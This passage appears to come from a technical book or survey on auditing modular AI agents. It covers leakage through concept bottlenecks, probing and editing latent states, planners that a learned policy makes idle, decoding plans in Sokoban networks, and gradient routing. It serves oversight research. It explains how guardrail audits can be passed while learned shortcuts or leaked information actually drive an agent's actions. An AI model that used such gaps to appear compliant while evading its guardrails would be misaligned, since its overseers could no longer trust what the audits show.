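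Parisini and colleagues identified two causes of leakage that matter for a robot with a guardrail. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the answer depended on, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple to compute the answer from the true concepts. A short, readable cost formula is attractive to an auditor, but if a training loss requires answers that the formula can't compute from the labelled quantities, training can push the encoder to distort those quantities.

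Equal performance doesn't rule out leakage. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents with concept bottlenecks that learned to cooperate in a simulated kitchen. Jointly trained agents earned about the same rewards as agents trained with a stop-gradient that kept the reward from training the concepts. The paper interprets this as a sign that the joint agents weren't gaining from distorted concepts. The evidence is weak, since the models of 3D shapes also performed equally well.

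Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. He proposes allowing leakage as long as the model still gives good answers when people correct its concepts, and training the model directly to do so. That standard is sensible for a doctor who wants a better diagnosis, but an auditor needs a stricter one for the values that a guardrail uses. Extra information elsewhere in the latent state may do no harm.

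### When the labels are wrong or the head ignores them

Concept labels can give a module's output the wrong meaning. CUB, the dataset of bird photographs, appears in 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed. Most work on CUB gives all images of a species the same concept labels, so a photograph of a bird's head can be labelled with the colour of its legs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) that these labels match what annotators recorded for the individual image only about 82 per cent of the time. A model with 97 per cent concept accuracy must therefore often be predicting what is typical of the species rather than what is visible in the image.

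Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the annotators' own records for each image. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70 per cent. The records are noisy and leave out fine visual detail, so 37.5 per cent isn't a strict upper limit. But when the researchers limited an encoder to small patches of the image, the accuracy of a classifier using its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Much of the extra information had come from parts of the image that a person wouldn't use to judge the concept. Even the patch-based scores for the wings or tail were often based on the bird's head.

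A warehouse team could make the same mistake by labelling "worker nearby" from the shift schedule. The encoder would learn to recognise busy hours and could score well on every test that used the schedule as ground truth. This fault differs from leakage. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that concept values can be unfaithful without leakage, and that a head can use leaked information even when the concept values are faithful.

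The head may also use information other than the labelled values. In a concept embedding model, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model displays a single score between 0 and 1, uses the score to mix the two vectors, and passes the mixture to the head. Training fits the score to a label but leaves the vectors free to carry any other information that helps the prediction. Saralajew and colleagues couldn't reconstruct such a model's predictions from its displayed scores. Parisini and colleagues note that removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts on CUB left a concept embedding model's accuracy essentially unchanged. Reading only the displayed scores would therefore tell an auditor little about what the predictions depend on.

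### Named modules that don't do their jobs

Neural module networks have the same problem across a sequence of modules. They answer a question by connecting small networks according to the steps it requires. For "are there more dogs than cats?", one module might find the dogs, another might find the cats, and a third might compare the counts. If the network is trained only to get the final answer right, the modules can divide these steps differently.

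In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' intermediate outputs on two datasets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The outputs differed from what the modules' names implied, even though networks of this type answer accurately. Subramanian and colleagues then added training losses on the intermediate outputs and redesigned some modules, which made the outputs much more faithful while reducing accuracy very little. This is encouraging for designers who can specify what each module should output, but it doesn't help with a latent state that nobody knows how to label.

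### Probing the interface

An auditor can probe a latent state for a quantity that the next module is supposed to use. If a linear probe predicts the worker's position accurately on new examples, the state contains that information in a simple form. A probe would succeed equally well on both versions of the two-number robot, because it can learn to take half the difference. It would therefore not reveal that a guardrail was wrongly treating the second number as the worker's position.

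As with LeWAM, a successful probe doesn't show that the next module uses the information. Koh and colleagues call accurate probes necessary but not sufficient for explaining a model through its concepts. Their best probes had an error of about 9 per cent on bird concepts in a network trained without concepts, compared with about 3 per cent for a concept bottleneck.

If a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A more flexible probe can help distinguish these cases, but it may find information in a form that the next module can't use. The auditor can also probe for information that shouldn't be there. If the worker's position is supposed to be unrelated to the time of day, but a probe predicts the time from the number labelled "worker", that number contains information about more than the worker's position.

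### Intervening on the interface

The auditor can test whether the next module uses a value as labelled by changing the value and watching the result. In the first version of the robot, changing the predicted state from (3, 4) to (3, 20) moves the worker far away and removes the penalty. In the second version, changing (7, −1) to (7, 20) also removes the penalty, so this test would pass even though the numbers don't mean what the auditor thinks. Changing the state to (7, 7) reveals the error. This appears to put the robot and the worker in the same place, but the cost converts the numbers to (7, 0), finds a gap of 7 metres and gives no penalty. An auditor should therefore try changes that are expected to trigger the guardrail, as well as changes that are expected to remove the penalty.

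Passing the test shows that the next module responds correctly to the values tested, but not that the encoder supplies those values correctly or that no other information leaks through. Parisini and colleagues found that in concept bottleneck models, poor results after corrections reliably indicated leakage, but good results didn't rule it out.

Concept embedding models show how a system can learn to do well on this test. Training often replaces a predicted concept with its true value, which selects the vector for "present" or "absent". The model can benefit by putting more information about the answer in the vector that the true value will select. A correction then gives the head information about the answer as well as the concept. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on two of five datasets.

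A failure has several possible causes. The value may mean something else, the next module may get its information by another route, or the edited state may be unlike anything in training. For example, if a real robot's latent state also encodes the worker's shadow, moving the worker but not the shadow creates a situation absent from the world model's training data. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when the X-ray model's head was linear, although its accuracy beforehand was similar, and they couldn't explain why.

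### Swapping in a module from another run

A third test is to train the whole system twice from different starting weights, then connect the encoder from one run to the world model and cost module from the other. If the combination works, the two runs use the same convention for the latent state, and neither half depends on peculiarities of the half it was trained with. Both runs could still contain the same error. For example, two encoders trained on the shift schedule would be interchangeable, but both would encode the wrong locations for the workers.

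If the combination fails, the modules may still be sound. In the ribbon shop, one run ended at 2 and 3 and another at 3 and 2. Joining the first run's converter to the second run's pricer gives a price of 4 euros instead of 6, because the runs used different units. The auditor can correct for this by fitting a simple conversion between the two latent states on observations that both encoders have processed. Here, multiplying by 1.5 restores the right price. If the swap then works, the runs differ mainly in convention. If it still fails, the runs may keep different information, or each world model may have learned to compensate for its own encoder's errors. The conversion has to stay simple because a large network could learn to do work that the modules fail to do.

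Independently trained concept bottlenecks undergo a version of this test whenever somebody uses them, since the encoder and head are first connected after training. Koh and colleagues' X-ray model had an error of 0.435 when trained this way, against 0.418 for the sequential model, whose head was trained on its encoder's outputs. With good labels, modules that have not co-adapted can evidently work together with a small loss of accuracy. Correcting every concept is also a kind of swap, because it replaces the encoder with a perfect one.

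### A bypass in driving systems

All three tests can miss a bypass if they examine only the interface and the next module. The best example comes from VAD and UniAD, two driving systems with modules for perception, prediction and planning. Researchers score such systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, partly by how closely their planned routes match the human driver's over the next three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the planning depended on perception. Ego status is the car's own motion, including its speed, acceleration and turning.

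| System | Distance from human route | Collisions | Crossings of road edge | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| VAD with its speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| VAD built without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% | – |
| Small network with ego status and no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% | – |

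When VAD was given blank images, its perception module detected nothing, yet its planned routes were on average only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. A small network with no cameras, given only ego status and a driving command, came as close to the human's routes as VAD did. The main reason was that the car drives more or less straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, so continuing its present motion is usually right.

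Li and colleagues describe the effect of blank images as minor, which is true for distance. But the collision rate rose by almost two thirds and crossings of the road edge by half, so perception was contributing something that the main score barely reflected. The speed test is weaker evidence of a bypass than the blank images, because any planner should choose a different route if it receives the wrong speed.

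They found another problem in UniAD, whose optional final step adjusts routes to avoid other road users. This step reduced collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised crossings of the road edge from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent, because its objective did not include the edge. An auditor who checked only for collisions would have approved the step.

These were open-loop tests, in which the car never follows its planned route. The speed and acceleration in each recording came from a human driver who could see the road. If the driver had begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner could appear to respond to the pedestrian by continuing to brake. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its speed results from its own earlier decisions, so a planner that ignores perception has no human reaction to copy. Li and colleagues warn that simulators differ from real roads, so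 a closed-loop result is also uncertain.

An auditor could intervene on the interface during closed-loop driving. While the car drives at a steady speed, the auditor adds a pedestrian to the perception module's output and leaves the ego status unchanged. If the car doesn't slow down, the planner isn't using perception where safety most depends on it.

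## Finding where planning happens in a trained agent

An auditor who has checked what reaches the planner still has to establish that the planner chooses the actions. During training, another module can learn to make the same decisions, leaving the module labeled "planner" with little effect on the agent's actions. Training can also produce planning in a network designed without a planner.

### MuZero without its search

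MuZero's planner is a tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the learned model before each move. MuZero uses this search for three purposes:

- It chooses actions when the trained agent acts.
- It chooses actions during training, and so determines the experience the agent learns from.
- It provides targets for the policy network. If the search tries left 30 times out of 50, right 15 times and staying put 5 times, training moves the policy's probabilities towards 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

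Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these uses of search in eight environments in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). When they removed search from action selection, the policy network chose actions alone. When they removed it from the targets, they replaced it with a search one step deep. In the table, an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. None of these three versions searches after training.

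| Environment | Search for targets only | Search for experience only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari game) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari game) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
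| Go on a 9 by 9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that never used the full search had a median of 46.7. Searching during training therefore raised the median by about 44 points, and searching while acting added only 10 more. An auditor who studied the search in the trained Hero agent would be studying a part the agent could do without.

Two environments were large exceptions to the median. In Go, the search raised the share of games won against a strong amateur program from 40 to 72 per cent, and in Acrobot it tripled the score. Because the same planner's contribution can range from negligible to essential depending on the environment, an auditor has to test it on the task the system will perform.

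Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search adds little because MuZero's learned model is inaccurate by letting trained agents search with a perfect simulator of the environment. The median gain across environments was only about 2 percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with the largest search, but the simulator also revealed information that the agent couldn't normally see.

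They also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at each depth without consulting the policy network. Performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator, and in Sokoban the agent did much worse than the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes, and that a breadth-first search exposes those errors. In MuZero's usual search, the policy steers the search away from most of these errors and also away from errors in the model. The policy therefore strongly influences which actions the agent chooses even when the search is on.

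### Copying a planner into a policy

In LeCun's design, this transfer from planner to policy is deliberate. The agent first plans in Mode-2 and finds a low-cost sequence of actions. It then gives the policy the same latent state and adjusts the policy's weights to bring its output closer to the planner's. If the planner chose a move of 4 metres and the policy proposed 3, training would push the policy's output towards 4.

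LeCun describes the result as a skill "compiled" into the policy. He proposes this because the agent has only one world model and can plan for only one task at a time, but it can run several policies at once. A trained policy can act alone or give the planner a first proposal to improve.

When the policy acts alone, the cost module still scores the present state and stores the score for later training. The world model may also predict the next state so that the agent can correct the model afterwards. A log would then show a cost and a prediction beside every action, even though neither influenced it. The log therefore has to record whether each action came from the policy alone or from planning, or an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent used these numbers to choose the action.

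A policy also preserves the costs the planner used while the policy was learning. Suppose the warehouse team trains the policy before adding the guardrail penalty. The shortcut past the worker costs 2 and the detour costs 6, so the planner takes the shortcut and the policy learns to do the same. The team then adds the penalty of 10, which raises the shortcut's cost to 12. The planner immediately switches to the detour, but the policy keeps taking the shortcut until somebody retrains it.

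If the policy only supplies the first proposal, the old cost can still influence the action. Suppose the policy has learned to propose a move of 5 metres, but the shelf is now 8 metres away. With the squared-distance cost and the step size of 0.25 used earlier, each revision halves the remaining gap, so the proposal goes from 5 to 6.5 and then to 7.25. A robot with time for only one revision would stop halfway between the old goal and the new one.

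### Sokoban agents with no planner on the diagram

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play this game with no component designated as a world model or planner. Their best-known version has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move, then outputs an action directly. They trained it using rewards, with no loss for predicting the next state of the board.

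Guez and colleagues trained the network on levels with four boxes. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating the future. The network's success rate dropped by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, as a planner might with extra time.

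Guez and colleagues defined planning by this kind of behaviour. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be denied the label just because it worked differently inside. The internal difference matters to an auditor because a collection of learned shortcuts could pass the same tests but fail in situations that a real planner would handle.

### Decoding the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a trained agent's network. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This definition doesn't require a separate world model.

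Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to answer two questions about a square from those numbers:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

A probe might compute the answers from the layout of the board, so probes trained on the raw board served as a comparison. The probes trained on the network's activity did far better. When drawn as arrows on the board, their decoded answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

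The arrows also changed as one would expect if the agent were planning. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves better and better during the wait.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a similar probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. This is clear evidence that the network contains information about its future moves.

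### Changing the plan

As with the probes of LeWAM's latent state, accurate decoding doesn't show that the network uses the information. The decoded plan could be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere, so researchers also edited the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same solution. Left alone, the agent took the short one. They then edited its activity by adding the direction that a probe had learned for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. Each percentage comes from 200 levels, averaged over five probes:

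| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, so without them as a control the results would have looked stronger than they are. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where edits using the probe's directions succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones.

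In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits on difficult ordinary levels, in a network they had trained themselves. Decoding scores run from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the percentage of edits that changed the action as intended, first on average and then when any of the alternative directions counted:

| What the probe predicts | Decoding score | Effect of edits, average | Effect of edits, best case |
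|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Probes could predict quite accurately which box the agent would push next, but editing that information rarely changed what the agent did. An auditor who relied on decoding scores would have rated this information almost as highly as information about the direction of box pushes.

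Edits to the agent's own route nearly always worked for Bush and colleagues but rarely did for Taufeeque and colleagues. Later work suggests this is because the agent's own route matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues' levels made the agent walk a long way before reaching the boxes, while the harder levels mix walking with pushing. The networks and editing methods also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

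A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Large edits made the agent act randomly, and small ones had no effect. An edit at one square can also conflict with the plan still represented at neighbouring squares, and the agent often returned to a better plan after the editing stopped.

### Where the plan is

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to trace how the network builds the plan. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number per square. In some channels, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right, and other channels represent the other directions in the same way. The paper counts 59 channels that carry the routes and calls them path channels.

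The weights between channels extend a route one square at a time. If the "right" channel is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right, where a box would be after the push. Because these weights represent what each move does, they encode part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry backwards along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets another route replace it.

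To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. They also strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solved a level on a 40 by 40 board.

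An auditor would struggle to divide this network into the modules of LeCun's diagram. The plan is spread over more than half the channels in all three layers, and the weights that represent the effects of moves also construct the plan. Nobody has found a separate cost module either. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a score attached to each candidate plan, didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't compare complete plans by predicted value. The later paper describes a simpler competition in which strongly active routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

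The findings held in four more networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. Sokoban suits these methods unusually well because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board.

### A world model recovered from behaviour

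An agent's behaviour may imply a world model even if nobody can find one inside the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous enough to cover policies, which one can view as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*.

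Their theorem concerns the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the whole state, and always takes the same action when given the same history and goal.
- The agent accepts many different goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then the lift", or a choice between several such sequences.
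- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 51 steps. The error is then at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. With 5,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.01. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have learned more about how its environment works.

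The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a push opens a jammed door with probability 0.7. An auditor asks a robot to commit to either "the door opens in at most k of ten pushes" or "it opens in more than k". The chance of more than six openings is about 65 per cent, so a competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so it switches to "at most k" when k is 7. From this switch, the auditor can infer that the robot's behaviour reflects a probability of roughly 0.7, without looking inside the robot.

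The result depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only goals for the next state, its choices give no useful information about these probabilities, even when it acts optimally.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

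The theorem doesn't show where in the agent the model is. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it returns the same estimate for any two agents that make the same choices. One robot could have a separate world model that stores 0.7 and a planner that reads it. Another could use an enormous table that lists an action for every history and goal. No entry in that table contains 0.7, which can only be inferred by comparing the entries for k = 6 and k = 7. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't establish that an agent uses the model to plan.

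A module labelled "world model" can even contradict the recovered model. In the puddle grid, end-to-end training made the module predict that moving right from A leads to C, when it leads to B. That robot had only one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But if a robot with such a module met the theorem's conditions, the recovered model would have to be close to the truth. It would therefore differ from the module's predictions, and the correct knowledge would exist only in the combined behaviour of the parts.

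Richens and colleagues suggest that safety auditors could use the method to extract a world model from an agent without access to its weights. The method is less useful for rare dangers. With 51-step goals and δ at 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.007, seven times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still contain almost no information about a one-in-a-thousand collision. The theorem also requires full observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, addresses this restriction.

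### Tests for a named planner

An auditor can test a planner by changing one thing at a time, after writing down what the diagram predicts.

**Removing the search.** The auditor lets the policy act alone and compares its actions with those of the full system in the same situations. Comparing only success rates could hide differences in the few situations where a guardrail matters. The test should include unfamiliar situations, although Hamrick and colleagues found that searching with the learned model helped only slightly in new Minipacman mazes. If the actions stay the same, the planner may be idle, or it may be choosing the same actions as a policy that has learned to imitate it. This test can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor needs the other tests too.

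Varying the search depth can help show where planning happens. If the robot would come too close to a worker on its fourth step into an aisle, a planner that looks three steps ahead should enter the aisle, and one that looks four steps ahead should stay out. If the robot stays out even when it looks only one step ahead, something other than the search is keeping it out. That could be the policy or the critic, which predicts penalties beyond the end of the search.

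The auditor should keep the number of simulated sequences constant when varying search depth, so that a deeper search isn't also a larger one. Hamrick and colleagues did this during training and found that searching two steps deep often produced a policy nearly as good as searching much deeper, with reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. The auditor should look for the predicted change in actions rather than for better results, because more search can lower performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 after training, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline.

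The auditor changes only the guardrail's penalty, keeping the weights, the observation and the world model fixed. With a penalty p, the shortcut has a cost of 2 + p and the detour has a cost of 6, so a planner that compares both routes should switch to the detour when p passes 4. As a control, the auditor can add the same amount to the cost of every route, which shouldn't change the choice.

| Behaviour as the penalty rises | Likely explanation |
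|---|---|
| The robot switches at 4 | The planner uses this cost to choose the route |
| The robot never switches | The policy chooses the route, or the search doesn't consider the detour |
| The robot switches at another value | Another cost or weight is involved, or the predicted state shows the worker in the wrong place |

This test settles the case that removing the search could not. If the robot takes the same route with and without the search, but switches at 4 when the search is on, the planner works and the policy has learned to choose the same route. If the robot never switches, the formula an auditor would be approving as the guardrail doesn't control the route.

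The test is easiest to interpret when the cost is a separate formula. MuZero's value and policy networks learned from the old rewards, so they would still steer the search towards the old behaviour after someone changed its predicted rewards by hand. LeCun's critic has the same problem with costs beyond the search. In either case, a partial change in behaviour wouldn't prove that the planner is faulty.

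The robot may still avoid a worker with the search off and the penalty at zero. The auditor then has to examine the policy with the methods that worked in Sokoban. If the policy is recurrent, the auditor can give it extra time before it moves, decode its intended route and edit that route. If the robot then follows the edited route, the policy is doing its own planning, and no guardrail on the diagram scores those plans.

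## Training methods that keep modules apart

An auditor can only report that a policy has taken over the planner's function, but designers may be able to prevent this by controlling which losses and training examples change which weights.

### Why training everything at once can fail

In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) noted that a network's design only suggests each module's role and showed that modules can prevent one another from learning anything.

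Glasmachers used a test module with 94 weights. It receives one of ten numbers, passes it through a layer of only four units and must output the same number. A single module learns this easily. He then joined several modules in a row and trained the whole chain to return the number it received. Each added module multiplied the training needed by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

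He also attached these modules to a network that classified handwritten digits with about 99.3 per cent accuracy without them. With one module attached, accuracy stayed near 99 per cent. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, training failed completely. The gradient for an early module passes through every later module, so it is of little use for training the early module while the later ones are still random.

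The chain is deliberately hard to train. Its four-unit layers use sigmoid units, which many newer designs avoid, and each unit multiplies the gradient passing through it by at most a quarter. LeWAM's encoder and branches trained together successfully, so joint training doesn't always break down.

The obvious remedy is to train one module at a time, which is easy here because the intended output of each module is known. But Glasmachers acknowledged that he had no method that would work across many tasks. He noted that training layers one by one usually gives worse results than end-to-end training because it can't use the labels and rewards that define the final goal.

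### Learning the goal cost last

A natural way to train a system with a world model in separate stages is to train the model to predict first and work on the cost afterwards. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) did this in two simulated navigation tasks. They trained a world model on top of I-JEPA, a pretrained image encoder that they kept frozen, and then froze the world model as well.

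At first, the planner minimized the squared distance to the goal in latent space, as LeWorldModel does. This distance was misleading in DotWall, where a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. When the ball is just behind the wall, its latent distance to the goal is small even though it still has a long way to go.

To correct this, Mylonas and Spyropoulos added an adapter, a small network that transforms both latent states before the planner compares them. They trained it on pairs of observations from the same successful trip, on the assumption that the later one is usually closer to success:

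L = max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier))

Here c is the adapted cost and m is a margin. With m = 1, a cost of 5 for the earlier observation and 6 for the later one gives a loss of 2. If the later cost falls to 4, the loss is 0. Training began with trips that started near the goal, where the original cost worked fairly well, and later trips started farther away. The planner generated each new round of trips using the latest version of the cost.

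The adapter raised the success rate from 54 to 98 per cent in DotWall and from 82 to 96 per cent in PointMaze, a U-shaped maze, with 50 trials in each task. In the 23 DotWall trials where the wall blocked the straight path, successes rose from 4 to 22. The encoder, world model and planner settings were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the cost function.

This loss updates only the adapter, so training the cost can't reduce the accuracy that an auditor has already measured in the world model. But modules can also adapt to one another through their training data, which a stop-gradient wouldn't prevent. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that a doorway is closed, the planner may never produce a successful trip through it, and the cost may never learn to favour that route.

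### Knowledge insulation in robot models

Robot designers have used stop-gradients on a larger scale. A vision-language-action model starts with a backbone, a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Designers then add an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's activity into motor commands. Since the expert starts with random weights, its early gradients can damage what the backbone has already learned.

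Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a robot that was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead. It ran π0, an earlier model in which the expert's gradients reach the backbone. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, places a stop-gradient, written sg, where the expert draws on the backbone through attention:

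expert's input = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

The backbone computes the values V_b and the expert computes the values V_a, while P_ab and P_aa are the shares of attention that the expert gives to each. Another stop-gradient blocks gradients through the backbone's contribution to P_ab. The expert can therefore use the backbone's values without changing the weights that produce them.

The backbone still has to learn about robots, so Driess and colleagues train it to predict actions too, in a coarser form that resembles text:

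| Loss | Backbone | Action expert |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text and coded actions | ✓ | – |
| Producing continuous actions | – | ✓ |

π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well. The extra loss adds about 20 per cent to the computation, but the faster learning more than makes up for it. On a set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, but each score has an uncertainty of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

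Because these models differ in more than the stop-gradient, a fairer comparison removes only the stop-gradient and keeps both losses. Without it, the model had trouble following instructions when putting objects in a drawer. It cleared a table well after training on one type of robot, but completed less of the task after training on many. Continuing to train on ordinary images and text also protected the backbone, and with that data the model often followed instructions well even without the stop-gradient.

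Driess and colleagues report that a simpler method, freezing the vision-language backbone completely, gave 0 per cent performance because the model hadn't learned enough about robots. LeWAM worked reasonably well with a frozen encoder, so how much freezing hurts performance depends on what the module learned beforehand.

Others have since adopted the method. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes its use in π0.6, a later robot model. *LabVLA* (2026) applies it to laboratory robots, using a backbone of about 4 billion weights. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats it as a refinement that can be combined with several ways of producing actions.

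For an auditor, the separation is narrower than it looks in the table. The backbone learns to predict actions as well as interpret images, so it is partly a policy. There is also no separate cost or planner to examine.

### Routing by example

A stop-gradient treats every training example alike. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead let the example determine which part of a network learns from it. In the simplest version, a layer with activity h passes on

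x = m · h + (1 − m) · sg(h)

The mask m has a 1 or a 0 for each unit. Because x always equals h, the mask doesn't change the network's output, but gradients pass only through units with a 1. If the ribbon shop gives the first of two units a 1 for ribbon orders and the second a 1 for string orders, training on each product's orders changes only the weights leading into that product's unit.

Cloud and colleagues used this method to divide an encoding of handwritten digits. The encoder turns each image into 32 numbers, from which a decoder reconstructs the image. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the second half, and added a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers towards zero. To check for leakage, they trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The test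 is demanding because an encoder trained on only one set of digits normally retains enough information to reconstruct the other set.

*Gradient Routing* also applies routing to a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The team added neurons, routed certain words in stories about forests and trees to these neurons, and deleted them after training to remove what the model had learned about the subject. The paper reports that the method also works on a model with 700 million weights. But in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of the team acknowledged that routing and deletion had hurt the small model's performance "a lot".

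The labels can be incomplete. In another language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed, an effect they call absorption. In a small grid world, they trained a policy with separate modules for reaching two kinds of square. Disabling one module steered the agent towards the other kind of square, even when only 1 per cent of the training data had labels.

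Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage to performance by changing where they apply the mask. They compute all gradients as usual, then discard those for the protected weights:

(g_removable, g_protected) → (g_removable, 0)

For examples that the protected weights should learn from, the method also switches off the removable weights, so that the network learns to work without them. Using it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia made training on other subjects about 6 per cent less efficient. Restoring the model's performance on biology took 92 million tokens (pieces of text) of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard removal method applied at the end of training. This is good evidence that little of the removed knowledge remained elsewhere in the model.

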